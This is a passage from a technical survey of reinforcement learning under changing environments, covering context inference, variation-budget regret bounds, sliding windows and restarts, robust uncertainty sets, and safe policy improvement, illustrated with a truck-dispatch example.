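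Xie and colleagues let the context move between episodes. In their dynamic-parameter MDP, each episode is an ordinary MDP with its own w, and the next episode's context depends on the last through a fixed probability rule, p(w′ | w). Their algorithm, Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), learns this structure from experience with several neural networks:

- One network turns the record of a finished episode into an estimate of w. Another must reconstruct the transitions and rewards from that estimate, which forces the estimate to carry the information that matters.
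- A recurrent network learns how w moves and predicts it for the next episode.
- The policy takes the predicted w as an extra input and uses it for the whole episode.

In one of Xie and colleagues' four simulated tasks, a Sawyer robot arm had to reach a target that it could not see. The target moved around a circle between episodes of 150 steps, and the reward was the negative distance between the arm and the target. Each method was run with three random seeds. LILAC had higher and steadier returns in all four tasks than SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and SLAC, which infers hidden variables within an episode but does not model how they change between episodes. SAC converged on an averaged behaviour, while SLAC's returns rose and fell as the task cycled. LILAC's performance hardly changed when the target's step varied from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, and it matched SAC when the target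 was fixed.

These results are learning curves from only three seeds. The target in the arm task also followed a perfectly regular path, which a recurrent network can learn to predict. The test therefore shows that LILAC can handle fast change when it is predictable, but not how it would do if the target jumped at random. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume that w never shifts during an episode.

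*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its model lets a context last for a random length of time and then jump without warning to a new value. For example, the bandwidth of a network connection may fluctuate around one level for a while and then abruptly move to another. The agent has to infer both the current context and how long it has lasted. At each step that length either grows by one or starts again at one, and the algorithm weighs the possible lengths by how well the data since each candidate starting point predict the newest observation. It can then discard data from before the likely jump. The agent still cannot predict the next context, so the most it can do is detect a jump quickly.

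*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) runs a test of this kind on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motor commands. Each of four hidden modes reverses the sign of three of the commands. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the mode changes every 250. BAPR uses a single policy trained for one reference mode. After each step, a separate set of networks estimates which motor signals produced the robot's movement. A filter like the one for the road compares this estimate with the signals each mode would have produced, and the agent corrects the signs of the next commands for the most likely mode.

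Zhang and colleagues trained every learned policy on 8.4 million steps and repeated the experiment with ten seeds.

| Agent | Average return with switching modes |
|---|---|
| Reference policy with no correction | 340.3 |
| ESCP, which learns a context from recent experience | 2,046.0 |
| SAC | 2,287.1 |
| RE-SAC-0, a variant of SAC with five value estimators | 2,360.2 |
| BAPR | 3,297.1 |
| Reference policy corrected for the true mode | 3,422.0 |

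The filter identified the right mode on 98.55 per cent of steps, with a median delay of three steps after a switch. BAPR beat SAC by 1,009.9 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 391.7 to 1,628.2, but it won on only seven of the ten seeds. Zhang and colleagues had required eight in their registered plan, and they report that the study failed its overall criterion. They had also trained the estimating networks on extra data labelled with the true mode, which is not included in the equal budget of 8.4 million steps.

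In a second task, with a simulated arm, the filter raised the share of correctly identified modes from 51 to 81 per cent but did not measurably increase the return. Zhang and colleagues explain that misidentifying a mode does little immediate harm if the mode affects a motor that is barely in use.

The uncorrected policy's score of 340.3 shows that the HalfCheetah test requires the agent to allow for the mode, but other benchmarks may not. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) argues that explicit inference can add little even when designers vary hidden parameters. The kernels may differ too little, or the current state may already reveal the parameter. For instance, in a grid world where a hidden wind keeps pushing the agent towards one wall, the agent's position is evidence about the wind.

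### Telling contexts apart

BAPR's designers knew the four modes in advance. An agent that has to learn the contexts from experience faces a much harder problem. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study it in a model called a latent MDP. There are M ordinary MDPs with the same S states and A actions. Nature draws one at random at the start of each episode and does not reveal which. Kwon and colleagues prove that for some latent MDPs, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

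(SA / M)^M / ε²

to find a policy within ε of the best. With 60 state-action pairs, the numerator is 8,000 for three contexts and one million for six.

The proof uses an example that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one of the contexts. Every other sequence of that length earns nothing and gives the agent no information about which context it is in or how close it came. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty comes from the contexts looking alike under almost every policy, not from randomness in the dynamics. The bound does not imply that the number of episodes must grow exponentially with episode length when M is fixed.

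If the agent learns after each episode which context it was in, it can find a good policy in a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem, with no further assumptions. For example, a depot might receive a report each evening on the state of the road. Without such reports, Kwon and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by assuming that the contexts differ by a minimum amount in every state and under every action, and that the agent starts with a good estimate of each context. In their simulations with seven contexts, a poor starting estimate led the algorithm to a wrong model and a worse policy.

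The length of each episode matters too. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, find the length that efficient learning requires when the next-state distributions of any two contexts differ by at least δ for every state and action. It is of the order of

log(L / ε) / δ²

steps, where L is the number of contexts. That is also about as many steps as the agent needs to identify the context with an error probability of at most ε. For a difference of 0.3 in on-time rates, two contexts and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 59 steps, up to a constant factor. For a difference of 0.03, it gives about 5,900. An agent can therefore detect large, lasting changes quickly, but slight ones may be over before it has identified them.

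The two-road problem does not meet the separation condition because the side road's rate is the same in both modes. Whether the agent can infer the mode therefore depends on which road it takes. BAPR has the same limitation, since two modes that differ only in a motor the policy doesn't use produce identical data.

### When the true context is outside the family

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues assume that the agent's model class contains the true model. If it doesn't, the belief can become more certain while the predictions stay wrong. Suppose a bridge closes and the main road's on-time rate falls to 0.3, below the rate in either of the filter's modes. If three of the next ten trucks sent by that road arrive on time, the belief in the bad mode rises from 0.1 to 0.998. The filter's predicted rate is then 0.6, twice the true one.

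More data make this worse. Each late truck multiplies the odds of the bad mode by 4 and each on-time truck by two thirds, so at a true late rate of 0.3 the odds grow by a factor of about 1.14 per truck on average. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the belief settles on the candidate closest to the truth in relative entropy, even if it is far from the truth.

The error doesn't always lead to a worse decision. With the side road at 0.80, a dispatcher who trusts the filter correctly leaves the main road. If the side road were at 0.50, the same dispatcher would keep the whole fleet on the main road, expecting a rate of 0.60 and getting 0.30.

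Comparing the predictions with actual arrivals would reveal the problem. Of 100 trucks in the bad mode, about 60 should arrive on time, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a count of 30 is far outside the expected range. But this check does not give the new rate, and the designer must then widen the family or drop it. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may differ significantly from the training systems unless the designers deliberately included its conditions, and that nobody can include every possible condition. Methods that track recent data do not need a family, but they lose some performance, by an amount that depends on how much the environment changes in total.

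### Contexts that follow the policy

In a dynamic-parameter MDP, the hidden parameters change according to p(w′ | w), which does not depend on the agent's policy. Xie and colleagues model these parameters as an autonomous dynamical system, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues draw each new context from a fixed distribution. Both models therefore describe drift. If the context responds to the policy, such a model can still fit the records, but it will attribute the agent's own effect to the environment.

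The main road from the earlier example has an on-time rate of 0.96 − 0.3x, where x is the share of the fleet sent on it. This road has no modes, but the dispatcher applies the two-mode filter to it, sending the whole fleet on it when the good mode is likelier and only a tenth otherwise. The fleet is large enough for one day's arrivals to settle the belief about which mode the road is in. As with replanning from fresh snapshots, the fleet swings back and forth. A day at x = 1, when the rate is 0.66, moves the belief to the bad mode, and a day at x = 0.1, when the rate is 0.93, moves it back. The records soon show good and bad days strictly alternating.

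A model with autonomous dynamics, fitted to these records, will predict a good day after every bad one. A dispatcher who plans on that forecast sends out the whole fleet after a bad day. The road then drops to 0.66, making that day bad too, and the model again predicts a good day. The fleet now gets 0.66 every day, compared with 0.82 under the old mix. The pattern in the records held only under the policy that produced it.

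The obvious fix is to make the model depend on the policy, for example by adding the fleet's share x to the kernel. The old records give only one point, a rate of 0.90 at x = 0.2, and a trial at x = 1 adds a second, 0.66. If the rate falls in a straight line between them, the best share is about 0.27, with an overall rate of 0.82. But the rate might stay at 0.90 until the fleet's share reaches 0.6, then fall to 0.66 at x = 1 as the road becomes congested. That would fit the same two observations, but the best share would be 0.6, with an overall rate of 0.86. Only trials at intermediate shares can distinguish these cases. If the road also has bad spells that the fleet doesn't cause, the dispatcher must vary the share within a spell to separate the two effects. Most policies have many more adjustable parts than one share, and each part may need its own trials.

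Some models can at least indicate that such data are missing. In a navigation task with two contexts, Killian and colleagues found that their model's predictions for one context had three times larger variance in an area the agent had explored only under the other. A model of the road could show similar uncertainty about untried shares, but only if x is one of its inputs.

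## Tracking change from recent data under a variation budget

After the bridge closure, a plain count of the last 20 trucks would have helped the dispatcher more than the two-mode filter. It would have estimated the main road's rate at about its true value of 0.3, give or take 0.2, even if nobody had thought of bridge closures.

To learn change as it happens, the agent repeatedly re-estimates the transition kernel from recent records, drops older ones, and plans again. Its estimates always lag somewhat because recent records are few and describe conditions that have already begun to change.

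### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that knows neither the rewards nor the kernel at the start, while both may change at every one of T steps. They limit the change with two variation budgets:

B_r = Σ over t of max over (s, a) of |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

B_p = Σ over t of max over (s, a) of ‖p_{t+1}(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁

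The distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. If the main road's on-time rate falls by 0.01, the probability of arriving late rises by 0.01, so the distance is 0.02. A fall from 0.90 to 0.66 uses 0.48 of B_p, whether it takes 24 weeks or one night. A recovery to 0.90 uses another 0.48, because the budget counts total change, not net change. A limit on the rate of change, like the one in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's sets, would rule out the overnight fall, but a budget allows such falls as long as the total change stays within B_p.

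Cheung and colleagues assume that the rewards and kernels change independently of the policy, so their budgets cover drift. (Whether an agent's own policy changes can use up such a budget is a separate question.)

They measure performance by dynamic regret:

Σ over t of { ρ*_t − E[r_t(s_t, a_t)] }

Here ρ*_t is the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the environment stayed as it is at step t forever. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the single policy that does best over the whole period, while dynamic regret uses a benchmark that changes policy whenever conditions do. If the main road drifts as before, by 0.01 a week, and the dispatcher never leaves it, the dynamic regret is zero up to week 10. It then grows by 0.01 in week 11, 0.02 in week 12, and 0.01 more each week after that. By week 24 it adds up to 1.05, or slightly more than one week of deliveries.

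The benchmark is computed as if the environment were fixed at each step, so the best policy in the real, changing environment might collect more reward. Cheung and colleagues prove that the difference is at most 4(D + 1)√((B_r + 2D·B_p)T), which is smaller than their regret bounds. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. They assume that D bounds this number for every transition kernel the environment passes through.

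### Windows and restarts

An agent can drop old records by using a sliding window, where it estimates everything from the last W steps, or by restarting, where it discards all its records at intervals. Either way, a short memory makes the estimates noisy and a long one makes them out of date.

The agent also has to keep collecting records on options it is not using, and most of these methods do this through optimism. An optimistic agent, like a pessimistic one, builds a confidence set around its estimates, but it plans for the best environment in the set. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for fixed environments, is the basis of several methods for changing ones. In a changing environment, a window also leads an optimistic agent to recheck options it has stopped using. Once the fleet has moved to the side road, records of the main road gradually drop out of the window and the confidence interval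 for that road widens. Eventually its upper end exceeds 0.80 and the dispatcher sends some trucks back to check.

Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, combine UCRL with restarts. If V is the total variation in rewards and kernels, the i-th phase lasts i²/V² steps, so with V = 0.5 the phases last 4, 16, 36 and 64 steps and keep getting longer. Within each phase they widen the confidence sets by the amount of variation in that phase, which the agent must know. The regret is then at most of the order of

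V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √A

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Earlier bounds counted the number of changes, which makes them useless for slow drift, where something changes at every step. A bound in terms of V stays small as long as the changes are small in total.

However, the constants are large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T. With two states, two actions, a diameter of 1, a total variation of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, Ortner and colleagues' bound is larger than T until T passes about 13 billion steps. The bound is informative about how regret grows, but a designer could not use it to guarantee a level of performance.

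### Why an average over a window can mislead

Averaging over a window works well for choosing between options when there are no states. Cheung and colleagues show that it can fail when actions also move the agent between states. Their example has two states, pictured here as two depots with two roads leaving each. At any time, one road leads to the other depot and the other loops back, and roadworks occasionally swap the two. A driver who takes the right road crosses in one step, so the diameter is always 1.

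Suppose the roadworks swap the roads three times in a window of 400 steps, once every 100 steps. The driver uses roads a₁ and b₂ for the first 200 steps, and a₂ and b₁ for the rest. On all but two steps, the driver takes the road that loops back.

| Road | Times taken | Times it led to the other depot |
|---|---|---|
| Depot 1, road a₁ | 101 | 1 |
| Depot 1, road a₂ | 99 | 0 |
| Depot 2, road b₁ | 101 | 1 |
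| Depot 2, road b₂ | 99 | 0 |

From these records, a crossing appears to take about 101 steps by the better road. Every record is accurate, but the driver tried each road almost only when that road was looping back. The average of several easily crossed kernels can therefore look almost impossible to cross.

With about a hundred observations per road, the confidence set is wide enough to include kernels with quick crossings. As the window lengthens, the set's margin for noise shrinks but the error remains. If the same pattern filled a window of four million steps, the 95 per cent confidence set would exclude every kernel in which a crossing takes fewer than about 110 steps. In general, every kernel in the ordinary set has a diameter of at least the order of √(W / log W). This ruins the regret bound, because errors in the transition probabilities contribute to regret in proportion to the diameter.

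### Confidence widening

Cheung and colleagues repair this by making the confidence set for the kernel deliberately larger than the statistics require. Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, runs in episodes:

1. At the start of an episode, look back over the last W steps. For each state and action, count the observations, N, and average the rewards and the next states.
2. Form a confidence set. Rewards may differ from their averages by 2√(2 log(SAT/δ)/N), where δ is the permitted probability of error. Next-state distributions may differ from theirs by 2√(2S log(SAT/δ)/N) + η.
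3. Find the rewards and kernel in the set that allow the highest long-run average reward, and the policy that is best for them.
4. Follow that policy until the step number is a multiple of W, or until the agent has taken some action in some state as often in this episode as in the W steps before it. Then go back to step 1.

The widening parameter η is new. Moving probability η/2 to the other depot changes a distribution by η, so with η = 0.1 the set always contains a kernel in which a crossing takes at most about 20 steps on average.

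The proof has two cases. If the current kernel lies inside the widened set, the set contains a kernel with a diameter of at most D, and the usual optimism argument applies. If the current kernel lies outside, then, apart from rare sampling errors, it must have moved by more than η during the window. That uses more than η of the budget, so it can happen in at most about B/η separate windows, and the argument fails for about W steps in each. In the depot example, each swap uses 2 units of the budget.

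Leaving out D, S, A and logarithms, and writing B for the two budgets together, the main terms of the regret are

BW/η + Tη + T/√W

The first term is the cost of windows in which the set misses the current kernel, the second is the cost of the extra optimism, and the third comes from estimating with only W steps of data. The best η for the first two terms is √(BW/T), which makes their sum 2√(BWT). This is of the same order as T/√W when W is about √(T/B). All the terms are then of the order of

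B^(1/4) · T^(3/4)

The full bound multiplies this by D · S^(2/3) · √A and replaces B with B + 1. With T = 10,000 and B = 1, the simplified formulas give a window of 100 steps, η = 0.1 and an average loss of about 0.1 per step.

This is weaker than the bound of Ortner and colleagues by a factor of (T/B)^(1/12), or about 3 when T is a million and B is 1. But the agent needs to know only the total budgets, not how much change occurs in each phase.

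### When the budget is unknown

A designer who does not know the budget B can choose W and η without it, but Cheung and colleagues show that the regret bound then grows in proportion to B and becomes useless once B reaches the order of T^(1/4). To avoid this, they divide the period into blocks. At the start of each block, a master algorithm picks a pair (W, η) from a list, restarts SWUCRL2-CW with it and records the block's total reward. Pairs that earned more become more likely to be picked in later blocks. The state at the start of each block depends on what the agent did before, so the master must be a method that still works when the environment responds to its past choices. This approach has the same regret bound as before, of order B^(1/4) T^(3/4), and does not require knowing B.

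Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, use the same idea in a simpler algorithm, RestartQ-UCB. It stores an optimistic estimate of future reward for each state and action, and does not estimate a kernel. At each restart it resets every estimate to the highest possible value, so that every action looks worth trying again. They first add a bonus for drift to each estimate, which requires knowing how much the environment changes between restarts. They then prove that the agent can do without this bonus, because it is the same for every action and so cannot affect which one looks best.

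Choosing the number of restarts still requires knowing the total variation budget. If a master algorithm chooses the number instead, the regret bound gains an extra term of order T^(3/4). At T = 10,000 that term is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 464, so when the environment changes little, choosing the number of restarts can add more to the bound than the change itself does. Mao and colleagues report that a later method by Wei and Luo avoids the extra term, but has to keep many copies of the learning algorithm running and switch among them.

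RestartQ-UCB was tested on a simulated combination lock that is hard to explore, with results averaged over 30 runs. When the lock changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a restarting algorithm that explored at random.

Restarting on a schedule wastes data if nothing has changed. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose restarting only when it seems likely to increase total reward. If n windows of time remain, continuing should yield n times the current reward per window. Restarting should yield one window at the reward received while learning and n − 1 windows at the best reward seen so far. If the current reward per window is 66, the reward while learning is 60 and the best is 90, restarting should yield more when 60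 + 90(n − 1) > 66n, which is true whenever at least two windows remain.

The rule assumes the agent can regain its best past reward. If a hard winter lowers both roads by 0.10, the main road earns 80 and is still the best choice, but with more than three windows left the rule triggers a restart that gains nothing. Nonaka and colleagues also propose partial restarts, which raise each estimate only by the most that the optimal value can have changed, and selective restarts, which update only some estimates. Their methods cut dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by up to 91 per cent on the combination lock and 74 per cent in randomly generated environments. These are small simulated tests, but they suggest much of the loss under scheduled restarts is avoidable when the environment has some structure.

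### What no algorithm can avoid

Mao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learning algorithm there is a changing environment, with S states, A actions, total variation B and diameter D, in which the dynamic regret is at least of the order of

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · B^(1/3) · D^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

The proof divides the period into L segments and puts a new, hard problem in each, so nothing learned in one segment helps in the next. A simplified version shows where the exponents come from. In each segment, suppose one action is better than the others by ε. An agent needs about 1/ε² steps to find it, so if each segment lasts T/L = 1/ε² steps, the agent loses about ε on most steps. The changes between segments use about Lε of the budget. Setting Lε equal to the budget B gives L = B^(2/3) T^(1/3), and the total loss, εT, is B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

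The regret of Ortner and colleagues' algorithm grows at this rate, so its dependence on B and T is the best possible. If B stays fixed while T grows, the average regret per step falls towards zero, because the agent eventually has enough time to recover from a limited amount of change.

If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate r per step, the budget is B = rT. The lower bound becomes r^(1/3) T, and the bound for SWUCRL2-CW becomes r^(1/4) T. Dividing by T gives bounds on the average loss per step that do not depend on T. For r = 0.000001, ignoring constants, the average loss is between about 0.01 and 0.03 per step, whether after one year or a thousand. A probability cannot fall forever, but the budget can keep growing if a road repeatedly alternates between good and bad conditions.

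Tracking accuracy depends on the change per observation. A road that loses 0.01 a week changes by 0.00001 per truck if a thousand trucks use it each week, but by 0.001 per truck if only ten do. A large fleet can therefore track the same road far more closely than a small one.

If nothing limits the change, dynamic regret can grow linearly with time whatever the agent does. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which of two roads will have a rate of 0.9 and which 0.6, and the whole fleet leaves before anyone knows the result. No dispatcher can average more than 0.75, while the moving benchmark earns 0.9, so the dynamic regret averages at least 0.15 a day. A dispatcher who always uses the same road also averages 0.75, so the daily regret against the best fixed policy is close to zero. Ortner and colleagues describe an algorithm by Abbasi and colleagues (2013) that uses this weaker comparison.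 Its regret against a given set of fixed policies grows only as √T, even if an adversary chooses the rewards and kernels, provided the adversary does so without seeing what the agent does.

Sublinear regret is also computationally hard to achieve when another agent affects the outcome and can change its policy arbitrarily, a result Mao and colleagues cite from Radanovic and colleagues (2019). Mao and colleagues therefore assume that the other agent changes its policy slowly. If it makes at most on the order of T^β changes over the period, with β below 1, their algorithm's regret grows as T^((β+2)/3), which is slower than T. Even then, the guarantee is only for a fraction of the best joint result, since the other agent may keep playing badly.

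### Equal budgets, unequal difficulty

These lower bounds describe the worst case for a given budget. One environment can be much harder to track than another with the same budget, as the two-road fleet shows. In each row of the table, the main road's on-time rate changes by a total of 0.20, and the side road's rate stays at 0.80. The dispatcher always switches roads three weeks late.

| Path of the main road's rate | Total loss from the three-week delay |
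|---|---|
| Falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovers, by 0.01 a week | 0 |
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.70, by 0.01 a week | 0.06 |
| Falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and recovers, by 0.01 a week | 0.12 |
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.70 overnight | 0.30 |

The first path never crosses 0.80, so the best road never changes. How often the best road changes matters, as does how fast the gap between the two roads widens when it does.

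Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, treat a changing environment as a smooth path and describe it by three quantities:

- Length is the accumulated rate of change in rewards and kernels, much like a variation budget.
- Curvature is the accumulated change in that rate, and is zero for steady drift in a straight line.
- The kink penalty sums, around each point where the two best actions tie, the inverse of the gap between them. It is large when the two stay nearly equal for a long time.

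They prove that the optimal values of actions move between two points on the path by at most

length/(1 − γ)² + curvature/(1 − γ)³ + kink penalty

This formula does not establish that curvature or kinks make tracking harder. Zhang and colleagues' first-order result limits the movement by the rate of change alone wherever the best action does not switch, so the added terms can only loosen the bound there. The support comes from experiments in a small ring-shaped environment, where paths with more curvature moved the optimal values further than other paths of similar length.

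They also built HT-RL, which estimates the three quantities from recent experience and adjusts a standard learning algorithm as it runs. It lowers the learning rate when the drift is fast or changing speed, and slows some updates when two actions are nearly tied. In tests with noisy drift, it improved the average return over training for all twelve combinations of four simulated control tasks and three algorithms. On a lunar landing task, it raised the final return of one algorithm, DQN, from 105 to 263. The baselines were the same algorithms at fixed settings, not a well-chosen window or restart schedule.

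### Robust sets that follow the data

A designer can also use a window to build a robust policy. Instead of fixing the uncertainty set before deployment, the agent re-centres it on recent data and plans for its worst kernel. The radius then has to cover three errors: the sampling error of an estimate from W observations, the drift since the oldest of them, and the drift still to come over the planning horizon, h. If the rate changes by at most r per observation, the radius is about

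1/√W + rW + rh

For an on-time rate, 1/√W is roughly the 95 per cent margin in the worst case, when the rate is near one half. The last term does not depend on W, so the best window minimises the other two. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (1/(2r))^(2/3)

and the first two terms then add up to about 1.9 · r^(1/3). At r = 0.01, the best window is about 14 observations and the radius before planning ahead is 0.41, which is far too wide to compare two roads that differ by 0.10. The cube root makes improvement slow, since the drift has to be eight times slower to halve the radius. (The average observation is only half as old as the oldest, so a more careful calculation gives a window of about 22 and a radius of 0.32, but the exponent is the same.)

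The fleet does better because it collects data faster than the road changes. With a thousand trucks a week and a drift of 0.01 a week, r is 0.00001. The best window is about 1,360 trucks, or ten days, which gives a radius of 0.04. Planning two weeks ahead adds 0.02, for a total of 0.06. This is close to the original fixed set's radius of 0.05, but the new set is updated as the road changes, whereas the fixed set no longer contains the true rate after week 5.

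Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, derive the first two parts of such a radius for machines with continuous movements. Their model, a Gaussian process, predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. That uncertainty reflects only how much data the model has, so a model fitted to plentiful old data can give wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Iten and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the prediction error is at most a multiple of the uncertainty plus a multiple of the total drift since the oldest record kept.

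Iten and colleagues used the result in an optimistic algorithm with restarts or a sliding window, and tested it on simulated robots and on a real remote-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full throttle, the best way to park was to slide into place. After 14 episodes the maximum throttle began to fall, until only ordinary parking worked. After 30 episodes, the version with restarts could park, but the version that kept all its data no longer could. In the simulated tests, the limit on the motors fell exponentially towards a floor, so the total change was finite however long the run, which allows the average loss to shrink to zero. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work.

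*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) comes closer to a moving robust set. It considers a decision with an uncertain outcome, such as how much stock to order, and records from a distribution that changes over time. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the recorded outcomes, with older records given less weight. The designer supplies a drift profile, which limits how far the distribution can move between each past date and the next. In one example, the observations are 1, −1, 2 and 3, from oldest to newest, and the drift is at most one third per period. The weights are 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, so the set is centred on a distribution with a mean of 1.85, while the plain average of the four observations is 1.25.

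Keehan and colleagues choose the weights by balancing sampling noise against drift, as above. They find that triangular weights, which fall in a straight line to zero with age, outperform both a sliding window and exponential smoothing across a wide range of problems. They advise against drawing a ball around each observation and taking the overlap. Each ball must be large enough to cover the noise in a single observation, so the overlap never shrinks to the true distribution, however many records there are, even without drift.

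Any set of this kind needs more data in high dimensions. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many observations for a single uncertain quantity, but 64 times as many for six quantities under the standard bound on the first-order Wasserstein distance. By the time that many observations have been collected, much of the data may be out of date.

Keehan and colleagues solve a one-period problem each time new data arrive, and they note that their method does not anticipate how later learning will affect later decisions. The optimistic methods handle whole MDPs with a variation budget, but they plan for the best kernel in the set. Lecarpentier and Rachelson plan for the worst kernel in an MDP whose set of possible kernels changes over time, but they assume the agent knows the current kernel exactly. None of these works gives a robust MDP with a kernel estimated from recent data and a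 radius set from an explicit variation budget.

Combining them would take more than substituting one set for another, because a budget limits the total change but not its timing. In the proof for SWUCRL2-CW, the current kernel may lie outside the set in a limited number of windows, and the regret bound includes the regret from those windows. A robust floor, however, has to hold now. If the remaining budget allows the main road's rate to fall by 0.24, the whole fall could come tomorrow, so a floor that covers it needs a radius of at least 0.24 from the start. To keep the radius small, the designer also needs a limit on how fast the rate can change, or has to accept that the floor will sometimes fail.

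Pessimism also removes an optimistic agent's incentive to recheck options it has stopped using. Suppose the fleet leaves the main road when its estimated rate is 0.80, with a margin of 0.04, and no truck uses it for ten weeks. With a drift of up to 0.01 a week, the rate could now be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.94. An optimistic planner assumes 0.94 and sends trucks to find out. A robust planner assumes 0.66 and stays on the side road, even if the main road has recovered to 0.90. Each further week without data widens the interval and gives the robust planner less reason to return. A planner using a moving robust set therefore needs to schedule trial trips. About a hundred trucks would bring the margin down to 0.1, but they would have to take a road that the robust policy has ruled out.

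## Updating a cautious policy safely after deployment

A pessimistic policy avoids options that have little data, so after deployment it collects no more data on them. Every pessimistic method therefore faces some version of a conflict between following its policy and learning about the options it avoids. For example, a planner with a moving robust set has to send trial trucks down a road that its own policy has ruled out.

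In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that conservatism can make a policy harder to improve after deployment. An offline method may give an action a probability near zero only because the action is rare in the dataset. A learner that later explores by sampling from that policy will almost never try the action, even if a few trials would show that it is good. They cite evidence from large pretrained models that further training mostly reweights behaviour the model already had, which can narrow its range further. They therefore recommend that designers who expect a policy to keep learning train it to leave some probability on uncertain actions and to revise its choices as evidence comes in. This is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

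The fleet can keep testing the side road with little effect on punctuality. Suppose a thousand trucks leave each week, and the on-time rate is 0.90 on the main road and 0.80 on the side road. Sending 5 per cent of the trucks by the side road lowers the overall on-time rate by 0.005 and gives fifty observations of that road a week. In other settings, such as drug dosing, a single bad trial can do serious harm, so the designer needs some assurance of safety before each change.

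### Testing each update against the current policy

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, ask for the following assurance. Let ρ(π, i) be the expected return of policy π in episode i, and let k be the latest finished episode. The new policy must satisfy

Pr( ρ(new policy, k + δ) ≥ ρ(current policy, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

where δ is how many episodes ahead the designer is looking and α is the accepted probability of deploying something worse. The current policy is one the designer already trusts, such as a doctor's initial prescription. Their method, SPIN, repeats four steps:

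1. Split the past data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its future return.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the current policy, each with an error probability of α/2.
4. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound. Otherwise keep the current policy and collect more data.

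The split matters because a search over many policies tends to find one that did well by luck. The search did not use the second part of the data, so that part gives a fairer test.

SPIN has to estimate how a policy would have performed in past episodes run under a different policy. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often than the policy that produced the records. The fleet's records come from the old mix, which sent a fifth of the trucks by the main road. To evaluate a policy that sends every truck that way, SPIN counts each on-time truck on the main road as 1/0.2 = 5 and each truck on the side road as 0. If the main road's on-time rate is 0.90, about 180 of a thousand trucks arrive on time by it, and the estimate is 5 × 180 / 1,000 = 0.90. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.06 for one week.

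SPIN fits a curve to the weekly estimates and extends it into the future. Suppose the main road's rate starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.01 a week, and the dispatcher has estimates for weeks 0 to 8 and must choose a policy for week 12. A method that assumes nothing is changing averages the estimates and gets 0.86 for the main road and 0.81 for the old mix. Extending the trend gives 0.78 for the main road and about 0.80 for the old mix, so switching to the main road would be a mistake. But a straight-line forecast four weeks ahead has a standard error a little over three times that of the plain average, so SPIN needs more data before it can approve a real improvement.

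Chandak and colleagues use the wild bootstrap to put a confidence interval around the forecast. The method randomly flips the sign of each error around the fitted curve, adds the errors back and refits the curve. The spread of the forecasts over many repetitions shows how far off the original forecast might be. The interval's coverage provably approaches its stated level as the number of episodes grows, so the guarantee is only approximate for a finite record.

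The guarantee also depends on three assumptions:

- Every policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time, without jumps.
- Every policy that produced the records gave each action at least some minimum probability.
- The agent's past actions do not affect how the environment changes.

The fleet's robust policy violates the second assumption because it never uses the side road, so a designer who wants to use SPIN later has to build in trial trips from the start. Chandak and colleagues chose the first assumption over the more common limit on changes in the kernel because, as with Zouitine and colleagues' bound, even a small change in the kernel can change a policy's return a lot when the discount factor is close to 1.

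SPIN was tested on a synthetic recommender system, where users' interests vary with the seasons, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a patient's sensitivity to insulin changes over time. Both experiments started from a nearly optimal policy, with α set to 5 per cent. The table shows results for the recommender system at four speeds of change, comparing SPIN with a similar test that assumes a stationary environment and with a version that forecasts the trend but deploys its candidate without any test. A violation is an update that does worse than the current policy.

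| Speed of change | Violations, SPIN | Violations, stationary test | Violations, no test | Gain, SPIN | Gain, stationary test | Gain, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
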